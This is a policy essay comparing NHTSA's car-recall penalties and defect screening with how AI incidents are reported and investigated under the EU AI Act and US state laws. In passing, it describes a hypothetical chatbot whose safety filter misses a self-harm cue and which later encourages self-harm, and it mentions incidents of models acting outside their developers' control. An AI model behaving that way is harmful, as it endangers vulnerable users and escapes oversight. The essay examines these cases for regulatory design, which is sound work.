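Of Ford's $165 million penalty, $65 million was due upfront, $45 million was for required work and $55 million was deferred, according to NHTSA. Ford has to build a system to analyse safety data, a laboratory to examine low-voltage electronics and a way to trace parts to individual vehicles. It must also review every recall from the previous three years and file new ones if it left vehicles out. An independent third party oversees the work for three years, and NHTSA can extend this to a fourth.

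The auditors at Hyundai and Kia report directly to NHTSA. This matters because an auditor who reports only to the company can do little if managers ignore the findings.

A company can pay much less than the announced total. NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements* shows that Hyundai paid upfront $54 million of its $140 million total and Kia $27 million of its $70 million, about 39% in each case. Ford's upfront share was about the same. Daimler Trucks agreed to a $30 million penalty in 2020, but half was deferred and NHTSA could forgive that half, according to FreightWaves' *Feds fine Daimler Trucks $30M for slow recall reporting*.

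Takata paid the smallest share of its penalty. Automotive Fleet's *Takata Civil Penalty Could Reach $200M* (2015) explains that Takata owed only $70 million in cash, and would owe the other $130 million if it broke the agreement or NHTSA found more violations. Takata paid two instalments of $10 million and then went bankrupt. By the end of 2021, NHTSA had received about $20.2 million in total, including small distributions from the bankruptcy.

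A deferred penalty still gives a company a reason to keep its promises. Required spending is a weaker punishment, because a carmaker probably needs a good parts-tracing system anyway. But it may protect drivers better than a payment to the government, especially if the company was late because its engineers and lawyers didn't share what they knew.

### When a late report becomes a crime

Deceiving people about a defect can be a crime, though recalling late isn't one in itself. Under section 30170 of the Safety Act, a person who makes false statements or conceals facts in required reports can face up to 15 years in prison if they specifically intend to mislead the government about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone. A person who didn't know the violation would lead to an accident causing death or serious injury can avoid this penalty by correcting the report within a reasonable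 time.

In the largest cases, prosecutors relied mainly on wire fraud, which means using electronic communications to deceive people for money. They accused Toyota of misleading customers about unintended acceleration, and they charged General Motors with wire fraud and with concealing the ignition defect from NHTSA. Both companies signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets their conditions.

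Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data on its airbag inflators. Only $25 million of the $1 billion it agreed to pay was a fine. The rest was compensation, with $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for people the inflators had injured.

General Motors paid prosecutors about 25 times as much as it paid NHTSA. So a company that conceals a deadly fault risks a much larger penalty from the Justice Department than from NHTSA, but one that only takes too long to decide on a recall may face just NHTSA's capped fine.

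### Can delay still pay?

Suppose that putting off a recall saves a carmaker $200 million, because owners scrap many of the cars before anybody repairs them. Suppose also that NHTSA has a 30% chance of finding out. If the company considers only money, it will delay unless the expected fine is larger than the saving:

0.3 × fine > $200 million

The fine would therefore have to exceed about $667 million, nearly five times the cap. At the cap, the expected fine is $42 million. Even if NHTSA were certain to catch the company, the company would still gain about $61 million after paying the maximum fine.

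These figures assume that a company caught by NHTSA keeps the whole saving. If it then has to repair every car at the original cost, it loses the saving and also pays the fine, and the fine needs to exceed about $467 million. The true figure is probably between the two, since some of the cars will already be off the road.

NHTSA could also improve its chance of finding out. If that chance were 60%, the necessary fine in the first calculation would fall to $333 million. One way to improve it is to pay employees who come forward. US law allows NHTSA to give a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects in a large case. In 2021 it awarded Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer, $24.3 million, which was 30% of the $81 million that Hyundai and Kia had paid upfront.

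A company may also have to pay compensation. General Motors' compensation fund paid victims and their families about $594 million on top of the criminal payment, for a total of nearly $1.5 billion. If a company expected to pay both when caught, a 30% chance of getting caught would mean an expected cost of nearly $450 million, well above a saving of $200 million.

A fault that injures only a few people, or whose victims can't prove what happened, may never lead to a large lawsuit or a prosecution. The cap matters most in these cases because little else discourages delay.

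Concern for reputation can lead a company to disclose a fault or to hide it. Covering up a fault risks a scandal, but announcing a recall brings bad publicity, and executives may prefer a possible scandal in five years to guaranteed bad headlines next week.

### Have higher fines changed behaviour?

Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety says that more active enforcement by NHTSA and larger penalties would do a great deal to make carmakers put safety first (Dolan, 2024, *Ford failed to comply with vehicle recall rules*).

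Repeat offenders show at least that moderate fines often fail to prevent further delays. Toyota paid $48.8 million in 2010 and $17.35 million for a late report in 2012, the maximum at the time according to Automotive Fleet's *Toyota and NHTSA Reach Settlement, Automaker to Pay $17.35 Million* (2012). Hyundai paid $17.35 million over a late recall in August 2014. One of the two late recalls behind its 2020 penalty was in 2015, so the earlier fine evidently hadn't fixed the problem. Bus and truck companies in the Volvo group agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2013 for late recalls and reports, a decade before the $130 million settlement over similar failures.

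But these cases can't show how many other companies recalled sooner because they feared a fine. A timely recall brings no penalty, so it doesn't appear in the list of settlements.

Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, more than twice the previous record. The cap on fines had doubled the previous October, but Congress also held hearings on General Motors in 2014, and the Takata recalls expanded rapidly. Either could have produced much of the increase, so it doesn't prove that higher fines work. An increase in recalls also doesn't necessarily mean that companies recalled vehicles sooner.

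A better measure would be the time between the first warranty claims or complaints and the recall. Researchers could compare that delay before and after each increase in the cap on fines, for large recalls where the cap limits the fine and for small ones where it doesn't. If higher caps deter delay, it should have fallen more for the large recalls. The data would still omit faults that companies never reported.

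The number of penalties has varied much more than the law has. FairWarning, a nonprofit news organisation, counted 49 penalties totalling $685 million from 2009 to 2016, and seven totalling $231 million in the nearly four years from 2017 to 2020. The average penalty rose from about $14 million to $33 million, but the number per year fell from six to about two. A carmaker considering a delay would have had reason to think a fine had become less likely.

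Politics may affect those odds too. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 162 corporate enforcement actions that the Trump administration cancelled in its first year back in office. That count covers corporate enforcement generally. For vehicle defect investigations, Sidley found no announced change in policy and more investigations than the year before.

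The calculation above also assumes that someone at the company is comparing the costs. General Motors' own inquiry found that staff had long treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience. A larger fine doesn't deter people who don't know they are making the decision it is meant to prevent. In such cases, the changes required by a consent order are more likely to help. Ford's order requires the company to share information between departments and make recall decisions faster.

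### How large are the fines in the AI laws?

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model. The article, as adopted in 2024, does not provide for periodic payments that grow while a developer remains in breach.

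The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. Any fine over the summer's breaches is therefore some way off, and the companies may argue that the incidents fall under the Act's research exemption.

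A ceiling based on turnover has an advantage over the American cap on car fines because it grows with the company. It exceeds the present car cap once annual turnover passes about $4.6 billion, and reaches the $667 million in the example at about $22 billion.

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek it, and only from developers above the Act's revenue threshold. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report critical safety incidents, but the Act sets no fine for those that don't. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

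These amounts are far smaller than what a company could earn by delaying. If taking a faulty chatbot offline cost its developer $50 million a week in sales, waiting four weeks would preserve $200 million. The developer would earn back a $1 million fine in less than four hours. The maximum EU fine would be 3% of its $2.6 billion in annual sales, or $78 million, which is still less than the sales it preserved by waiting.

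Some faults cost less to fix. If a small update can correct the behaviour without driving users away, the developer gains almost nothing by waiting, and a modest fine may be enough to deter delay. The risk of delay is greatest when the fix would remove a popular feature or require withdrawing the model, or when a report would interrupt the launch of a new model.

Besides fining a developer, a state can sue it, as California has sued OpenAI, and injured users can bring their own cases. But a lawsuit comes after somebody has learned of the harm, while a reporting fine is supposed to make the company disclose what outsiders don't know. A fine of $1 million is far too little to do that. A percentage of worldwide turnover, as in the EU, would be a better starting point for the American laws.

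### Would heavier fines make companies look less hard?

A company that expects a heavy fine for reporting a known defect late may try to avoid finding defects, by investigating fewer complaints, testing less or discouraging staff from writing down their suspicions. An AI developer can do this more easily than a carmaker, because much of what anyone knows about its models comes from tests it chooses to run.

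When NHTSA sets penalties under its 2016 rule, it can consider whether a manufacturer actively looked for safety problems, trained its staff to report them and checked that the system worked. Failing to act can count against the manufacturer. NHTSA can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, and it may treat an order for replacement parts as a sign that the company knew of a defect.

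The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's predecessor objected that a large company needs time to collect and assess what its employees know. NHTSA partly agreed. It dropped the suggestion that it would automatically attribute every employee's knowledge to the company, and said that when a piece of information means little by itself, the company's process for passing it on matters more. This rule makes sense for AI too. A tester who sees an odd transcript may not understand its significance, but a developer with no way to connect it to 40 similar complaints should be responsible for the result.

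NHTSA was less accommodating when another trade group argued that a good-faith dispute over whether a defect exists shouldn't make a company look defiant. The agency replied that such a dispute is not a mitigating factor. That rule may work for brakes, where there are decades of comparable cases, but it would be too harsh for AI models while experts still disagree about what some behaviours mean. It would be better to fine developers for withholding facts, and to use the investigation to resolve disputes about what those facts mean.

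Companies also need a reason to come forward once they are late. If a developer discovers an old incident it should have reported last year, it might face a certain fine if it confesses but only a 30% chance of one if it stays silent. Confessing is then cheaper on average only if it reduces the fine by more than 70%. But if deliberate concealment doubles the fine, a reduction of just over 40% is enough. The discount and the extra penalty therefore work much better together than either does alone.

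When NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, sets a penalty, it can consider whether a company was forthright, tried to conceal information or gained financially from the delay, but its 2016 rule sets no fixed discount for confessing. NHTSA also rejected a request to waive penalties for first offences, saying that its first case against a company often concerns a serious violation. A published discount for reporting before the agency asks would be more useful than a waiver, because a company could count on it only if it came forward.

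The penalty should also keep growing until the company reports. If the fine has a fixed maximum, a developer already a month late has much less reason to report today instead of next month. In the chatbot example, each extra day offline costs about $7 million in sales. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine would have to rise by about $24 million a day to remove the gain from waiting. The daily increase could be smaller if detection were more likely, and it should depend on the developer's size.

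## Why do agencies miss defects they were told about, and how should AI reports be screened?

General Motors paid large penalties for reporting its faulty ignition switches late, but NHTSA had been receiving reports about the switches since 2003. Drivers, a state trooper and NHTSA's own crash investigators described the fault. A screener in the agency's Office of Defects Investigation proposed investigating its effects, but the office never opened an investigation. A right to report problems with AI models would achieve little if an agency handled the reports in the same way.

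### What ODI had in its files

In the recalled GM cars, a faulty ignition switch meant that a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key from "run" to "accessory", which cut power to the air bags. The fullest account of what NHTSA knew is *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. The office counted 9,266 complaints about the recalled models between January 2003 and February 2014. GM had also sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports, which describe faults that customers and repairers had raised with the company, and about 2,000 reports of deaths and injuries. These totals cover all problems with the cars, not just the switch.

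Some of the complaints were precise. In September 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that their knee had hit the keys and shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles per hour. The contractors who entered this complaint into ODI's database filed it under headlight switches. In June 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a letter calling the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and explaining that the dealer's service manager had turned the ignition switch with his own knee.

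GM filed its own reports inconsistently too. It classified one employee's account of the fault as an engine cooling issue, another as an electrical problem, and a bulletin to dealers about the key as a steering issue. Anyone who searched a single category would have found only part of the evidence.

The best evidence came from a state trooper's February 2007 report on a fatal crash in Wisconsin. The trooper wrote that the ignition switch appeared to have been in the accessory position, "preventing the air bags from deploying". The trooper had also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt ignitions turning off while the car was being driven. GM passed the report to NHTSA that June.

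Two ODI employees read the file, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One, an air bag investigator, noted the switch's position but blamed the long delay between the car's first and final impacts. NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations team had examined the same crash and listed the switch as a possible cause. The team said it sent ODI its findings in April 2007, and ODI told the auditors that its staff did not review them.

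### Why ODI turned down an investigation

In September 2007 a screener proposed investigating why front air bags in Cobalts and Ions were failing to deploy. The proposal cited 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. A panel of ODI managers and staff declined it in November and recorded no reason.

The air bags didn't deploy because they had no power. ODI staff later told DOT OIG that the panel had believed the air bags didn't deploy because the drivers weren't wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. This was plausible, since carmakers do program air bags not to deploy on rough ground, but the panel was looking for a reason that working air bags might not deploy.

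The air bag investigator also argued against opening a case because the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had missed the meeting, disagreed and told ODI that, given the fatal crashes, this was "one we want to jump on". ODI asked the screener to keep monitoring the problem, but the screener left in 2008 and nobody took over.

Another screener considered reviving the proposal in 2010 but dropped it because the complaint rate was falling. In 2011 ODI compared 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems. The Cobalt ranked 15th for complaints, but fourth for fatal incidents and second for injuries. From 2012 GM sent its field reports in a newer Word format that ODI's software could not read, and ODI didn't notice until after the recall. Staff had read one of the 13 reports from this period that may have concerned the switch.

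In an April 2014 statement published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA said it had examined the available information several times without finding sufficient evidence. In its own review a year later, NHTSA acknowledged that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" other people's explanations and had misunderstood how the air bags worked, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case* (2015).

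The review also blamed GM for hiding information. When ODI asked about crashes in which air bags had not deployed, GM said little and claimed legal privilege, and ODI analysed the incomplete answers instead of demanding better ones, as Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015) recounts. But ODI could have identified the fault without GM's help. Majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded that NHTSA had ample information by 2007, according to the committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014).

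The right documents are easier to pick out in hindsight. ODI received at least 40,000 complaints a year from 2010, and a knee hitting a key ring doesn't sound deadly. That may excuse the person who skimmed the 2003 complaint, but it is a weaker excuse for the two people who had the trooper's report.

### Was this one bad decision?

The audit found similar problems throughout ODI. In 2014 one employee read every incoming complaint, about 330 each working day, and spent roughly half the day on other duties. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 44 seconds per complaint. The employee forwarded about 10% of the complaints to eight more specialised screeners. Three screeners who analysed air bag incidents had no training in air bags, and the staff who interpreted ODI's statistical tests had no training in statistics.

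ODI's managers also disagreed about how much a screener had to prove. The head of the screening division expected screeners to find the root cause before proposing an investigation, but ODI's director thought this was unnecessary. As a result, some screeners did investigators' work, including one who put a brake part in a freezer to see how ice affected it.

ODI also preferred cases that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of its investigations did in 2011 and 2012. One manager worried that too many fruitless investigations would make ODI lose credibility with manufacturers. But an office can raise its success rate by refusing uncertain cases. In 2013 ODI declined 32 of 56 proposals about cars and light trucks, and it didn't document a justification for 18 of those decisions. Screeners adapted by holding back proposals theyexpected ODI to decline. One didn't propose an investigation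 into hoods that flew open on the road because earlier proposals about hood latches had failed.

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. In a follow-up audit of older recommendations, DOT OIG (2016) found that ODI had written a training plan but not carried it out.

ODI then reorganised and grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened slightly fewer investigations a year than before. In its 2023 audit, DOT OIG found that 26 of the 27 investigations it reviewed from 2018 and 2019 had missed ODI's own deadlines. The preliminary evaluations among them had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. In a smaller sample from 2021, seven of eight missed the target.

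ODI's records were poor as well. About half of the preliminary evaluations that the auditors checked on NHTSA's website were missing at least one document. ODI was supposed to give each potential defect under review a priority score, but 74 of 182 had none, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors also followed ten of the highest-scoring problems, and more than eight months later ODI was still reviewing five of them. Three of those were red on its grid of severity and frequency, and ODI had not opened an investigation into any of them.

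In another case, ODI decided not to investigate because it understood from discussions with the manufacturer that a fix was coming soon. When ODI checked four months later, the manufacturer couldn't recall the discussions and had done nothing.

NHTSA replied that missing internal deadlines did not show that its safety work was inadequate, because it doesn't wait for an investigation to close before pressing a manufacturer to fix a defect (Insurance Journal, *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes*, 2023). That is partly fair, since many recalls follow informal talks. But informal talks need better records than formal ones, because outsiders can't otherwise find out what the two sides agreed.

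NHTSA has since shrunk. It had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, according to Fortune (2025), and Claims Journal reported in July 2025 that it was shrinking from 772 to 555. Those figures cover the whole agency, not just ODI. NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics* show 76,304 complaints and 38 new investigations from April 2025 to March 2026, or one investigation for about every 2,000 complaints.

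Sidley's count, given earlier, suggests that the cuts didn't reduce the number of investigations NHTSA opened in 2025. But opening a case takes much less work than finishing it, so investigations may still have become slower. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 22 audit reports for the six months to March 2026, none of them on NHTSA.

### What would have caught the switch

In this case, the failures came after the reports reached ODI. Staff and contractors sorted related reports into unrelated categories, and the people who did see the crucial facts didn't understand that a switch could disable an air bag. Everyone had a way to report the problem, so better access would only have brought ODI more letters like the one it already had from the Cobalt owner.

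Hiring more people solves only part of this, as ODI's growth after 2016 suggests. Requiring written reasons might have helped more. If the panel had published its view that unbelted drivers and rough ground explained the failures, an engineer or a victim's lawyer could have pointed out that the air bags had no power. A defect petition could have forced NHTSA to publish its reasons, but nobody filed one.

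An AI product can easily have the same kind of fault, where one part causes the harm and another gets the blame. Suppose a chatbot summarizes long conversations to save space, and its safety filter reads the summary instead of the full text. If the summary leaves out an early mention of self-harm, the filter won't react to a dangerous reply hours later. One user might complain that the chatbot was cruel, and another that it forgot things. A screener who files these complaints under "tone" and "memory" has made the headlight mistake, and one who doesn't know that the filter depends on the summary may never connect them.

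Developers can't rely on automated monitoring to catch every defect. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Why raw counts mislead

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, with the collision reports that companies testing such cars must send to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The companies must also report the miles they drove.

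Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed about flat while the number per million miles fell. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the study doesn't prove that the cars became safer, but it does show how a count alone can hide an improvement.

From month to month, the news-based incidents and the mandatory reports had a correlation of only 0.12. When the researchers used each record to sort the months into phases of risk, the two agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. An agency that chose its AI investigations from news coverage might do little better than chance.

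Even mandatory reports can be a poor basis for comparing systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) argues that a fair comparison requires the same definition of an event, a measure of exposure, similar conditions of use and similar ways of capturing failures. NHTSA's crash data on automated driving falls short on several of these. For example, some companies learn more about their crashes than others do, and several reports may describe the same crash.

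Suppose that an agency receives 200 reports that a general assistant encouraged self-harm and 40 reports that a companion chatbot did. The assistant has 500 million users and the companion has 10 million:

200 ÷ 500 million = 0.4 reports per million users

40 ÷ 10 million = 4 reports per million users

Chance is unlikely to explain the companion's higher rate, because at the assistant's rate the companion would have had only four reports.

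The ranking can change with the measure of exposure. If the assistant's users have ten conversations a month each and the companion's users have 200, the totals are five billion and two billion conversations. The assistant then looks worse, with 0.04 reports per million conversations to the companion's 0.02. An agency should calculate both rates, because the rate per user is a better guide to the danger each person faces and the rate per conversation is a better guide to how reliably the product behaves. It should also consider the total number of people reporting harm, which is five times as high for the assistant.

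The ignition switch case shows the risk of relying too heavily on complaint rates. ODI twice used them as a reason not to investigate, first because the Cobalt's rate was similar to its rivals' and later because the rate was falling. Both observations may have been correct, but neither explained why people had died in crashes where the air bags didn't deploy. Rates are useful for deciding which files to review first, but an agency shouldn't use a low rate to close a file that reports a death or gives a plausible account of the cause.

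### Most alarms will be false

Suppose that an agency receives 10,000 reports about AI models, of which 100 reflect real defects. Its first screen catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Real defects flagged: 0.9 × 100 = 90

False alarms: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

The screen flags 585 reports, but only 90 of them, about 15%, describe real defects. The screen is fairly accurate, but false alarms outnumber real defects because real defects are rare among the reports. An agency that expected most of its flagged cases to succeed, as ODI did with its investigations, would need a much stricter screen and would miss more defects.

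Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few defects. If the screen caught 99% of real defects instead of 90%, the agency would find nine more, and about 17% of flagged reports would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% instead, the screen would flag only 189 reports, and nearly half would be real.

Software can do some of the screening. In *A Check Engine Light for the Automotive Industry*, Jones, Kempegowda and colleagues tested a method that looks for an unusual share of complaints about one component of one vehicle. It flagged 19 of the 24 vehicles in the GM ignition recalls, on average more than seven years before the recall. But it also produced 15,490 alerts from NHTSA's complaints since 1996, about 530 a year, which is many times the number of investigations ODI opens. The researchers, some of whom work for a company called DrivePulse, say they can't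 tell how many of these alerts reflect real defects.

Software like this can show screeners where to look, but it wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome in 2007, when a screener had already found the air bag problem and the panel misunderstood it.

### A procedure for screening AI reports

The form should ask for the transcript, the date and time, the product, the model version if the user knows it, and the result of any attempt to repeat the problem. Nobody should have to repeat a conversation about self-harm to report it. Many users won't know the model version, but the developer can usually work it out from the date and time. NHTSA's 2015 complaint form didn't let people attach photographs or police reports, though the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepted up to 25 files.

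If the agency asks for evidence, some people will give up halfway through the form, and others won't want officials to read an intimate conversation. The agency should therefore accept and count reports without transcripts, but send them for testing only if they resemble other reports or describe something serious.

Screeners would then merge reports of the same fault into one file. Sidhu and colleagues call it an open question whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many. For screening, the agency can record both by keeping one file for each suspected fault and counting the people and conversations in it. Screeners should group reports by what the model did and in what circumstances, and ignore the category the user picked from a menu. They will sometimes merge different faults, so they need to keep the original reports and be able to split a file.

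Reports of a death, a serious injury or a model acting outside its developer's control should skip the queue. A named official would have five working days to decide whether to ask the developer for records, however few reports there were. The deadline matters because the 2023 audit showed that ODI could rate a problem red and still leave it for months. Some people will exaggerate to get faster treatment, so the official should first check basic facts, such as whether the reported death happened.

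Mass-generated complaints are a newer problem. One person with a language model could write 10,000 differently worded complaints overnight, perhaps about a competitor. Developers could attach a code to each conversation to prove it took place, and the agency could check the code without revealing to the developer who had complained. This system would cost developers money and need an exception for people who don't have the code, such as a dead user's parents. It also wouldn't stop someone from automating thousands of real conversations, so the agency should count people as well as conversations.

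Agencies shouldn't dismiss a file because a campaign is behind it. Complaints about the X-cars surged after the television film, but complaints prompted by a campaign can still be valid. An agency can resolve thousands of copies of the same complaint with one good test.

The agency should run that test itself. Lin and colleagues point out that the company operating a system usually has the best data but also an interest in the result. The cheapest method is to replay the user's transcript up to the harmful reply and have the same model version generate the next reply many times. At five cents per reply, 3,000 attempts cost $150. This measures how often the model fails from that point on, but not how often ordinary conversations reach that point. Measuring that would require simulating whole conversations. At 300 replies each, 3,000 conversations would cost $45,000, so it makes sense to simulate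 them only after the replay has produced something worrying.

The testers must know how the product works, including what its instructions, memory, filters and tools do. They should also write down at least one explanation they have not ruled out. In the GM case, that might have kept the trooper's theory under consideration. People with these skills are expensive, and developers will try to hire them.

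Finally, the agency should give a written reason for every file it closes and assign a named person to every file it decides to monitor, with a replacement when that person leaves. Someone outside the screening office should regularly re-examine a sample of the closed files, and the choice of files matters because a random sample would include few real defects. Suppose the test confirms 80% of the 90 real defects, and 5% of the 495 false alarms also pass because the behaviour is repeatable but harmless. The agency would then close 488 flagged files, of which 18 concern real defects. A random sample of 100 would contain three or four of them.

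The 9,415 reports that the first screen set aside contain only ten real defects, so a sample of 100 would probably contain none. It would be better for the agency to search them each time it confirms a defect. That takes little effort and would also show the agency how long it had been missing the problem.

The table estimates the staff time for 10,000 reports. The time per item is an assumption, and a day means eight hours.

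| Step | Work | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Checking evidence, merging duplicates and spotting mass complaints | Five minutes for each of 10,000 reports | 104 |
| Urgent reports | One day for each of 100 reports | 100 |
| Reproducing the behaviour | Two days for each of 585 flagged reports | 1,170 |
| Independent check | One day for each of 100 closed files | 100 |
| Total | | 1,474 |

This work would take about six people, each working 236 days a year, the figure DOT OIG used for ODI. In 2015 NHTSA estimated that 92 more staff would cost $23.64 million, according to Automotive Fleet, or about $257,000 each. At that rate six people would cost about $1.5 million a year, though AI specialists would probably be paid more. If an agency received as many reports as ODI does, it would need about 48 people for screening alone.

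Testing takes nearly 80% of the time, and most of that is spent on false alarms. If better evidence from users cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, the agency would test 189 reports instead of 585, and three people could do the work instead of six.

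## Who can start an official inquiry into an AI model today?

In the EU, it is mainly the AI Office that can investigate an AI model, and it can do so whenever it chooses. Companies that build on a model, people who work for its developer, and a panel of scientists can each ask it to investigate. Ordinary users can complain about some chatbots, but they have no official form for complaining about the model inside one. In the United States, anyone can write to several agencies. None of these routes gives the filer a reasoned decision by a deadline, which a car owner gets by filing a defect petition.

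### The AI Office acting alone

Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, the AI Office should be able to investigate possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models on its own initiative, after its routine monitoring, or at the request of a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules.

The AI Office's power to open an inquiry on its own initiative is the broadest route, since it doesn't require a complaint. The office can act on a news story or a developer's own incident report. But nobody outside the office can hold it to a deadline, and if it decides not to investigate, there is no complainant to whom it must explain why.

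### A majority of sixty experts

The scientific panel is the only outside body whose warnings the AI Office must process by a fixed date. The Commission appointed its 60 members, independent experts who are mostly academics, on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

The panel can send a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that asks the AI Office to look into a model. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to have reason to suspect either that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The first ground is the closest thing in the Act to a car defect, because the panel can point to a danger without showing that the developer broke a rule.

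The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 votes when the panel is full. It must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the developer. The AI Office can ask for more information, and it has two weeks from when the alert is complete to decide whether to use its powers.

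Two weeks is much faster than the 120 days NHTSA has for a defect petition, a deadline it usually misses. But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons. Oddly, the regulation does require reasons if the AI Office refuses a smaller request, in which a panel member who leads a task, backed by a third of the panel, asks for documents from a developer.

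The public may not hear about an alert either. The regulation lists what the panel's secretariat must publish, including members' names, their declarations of interest and the panel's opinions, but it doesn't mention alerts or decisions to close them.

Members also have little incentive to prepare an alert on their own initiative. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests, but not for these alerts. A member who suspects a problem would have to assemble the evidence unpaid and persuade 30 colleagues.

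The panel doesn't have to consider anything a member of the public sends it. The nearest alternative is a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders, which the chair may have the secretariat organise if at least three panel members ask. The hearing's conclusions are public. A researcher with good evidence about a chatbot could also email a panel member. This may well be the most effective thing an outsider can currently do under the Act, but it depends on the researcher knowing whom to write to and on that member having time.

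*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the scientific panel's alerts in the year from August 2025, before it gained full powers. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* page, updated on 5 November, lists that meeting but no qualified alert. Given the publication rules, this doesn't prove that none has been issued.

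### Companies that build on someone else's model

A downstream company can complain to the Commission that a developer has broken Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties cover technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright and a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, they also cover risk assessment, cybersecurity and serious incident reporting.

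Under *Article 89*, a downstream provider that files a complaint must explain why it qualifies, state the facts, identify the provisions it thinks the developer broke, and give its reasons. It sends a signed form by email. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), it receives a reference number, and the AI Office will tell it if the complaint is ineligible. The Commission promises to examine the information but sets no deadline and doesn't promise to report what it decides.

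Downstream companies often have excellent evidence. The company behind a companion chatbot can see thousands of conversations and may be able to run the same ones on a rival model. But it has good reasons to keep quiet. It can't complain anonymously, and the trade news site PPC Land notes that the developer can gain access to the case file to defend itself. Few companies will want to accuse a supplier that sets the prices they pay and controls their access to the next model. If the chatbot has harmed someone, the company may also worry that investigators will blame its instructions instead of the model.

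The Commission's guidance sets no minimum size for a downstream company. A consumer group that wanted to complain might therefore qualify by launching a small chatbot in the EU, though it would have to argue that it really was providing a product.

### What is left for an ordinary user

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 85*. In the terms used for cars, this is a complaint rather than a petition, though the authority can't ignore it.

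The AI Office is the relevant authority for some AI systems and has an online form for complaints about them. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55 from this form. A separate form covers those articles, but only downstream companies can use it. An ordinary user therefore has no dedicated way to complain about a general-purpose model itself.

The user can still complain about the product. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It also supervises systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT is in the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. If a different company had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model, the complaint would normally go to a national authority.

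Suppose a user has a transcript in which a chatbot encourages self-harm after several hundred messages. The Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The form covers a complaint that the chatbot breaks this ban, but not a complaint that the developer failed to assess and reduce the risk of such replies, because that duty is in Article 55. The second complaint is probably more accurate, since nobody seems to have designed the chatbot to manipulate anyone. For the complaint to count, the user would have to make the more serious accusation, which is also harder to prove.

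Filers must identify themselves, say in which country the incident happened and describe the breach in detail. They get a reference number, and the AI Office will tell them if the complaint is outside its remit. If they agree, it may forward the complaint to a national authority. It doesn't promise to tell them the outcome of a complaint it accepts.

A user can also prompt an investigation indirectly, by complaining to a national authority about a product. That authority can then ask the AI Office to investigate the model inside it. Either body could decline, though, and the user would have no right to the AI Office's reasons.

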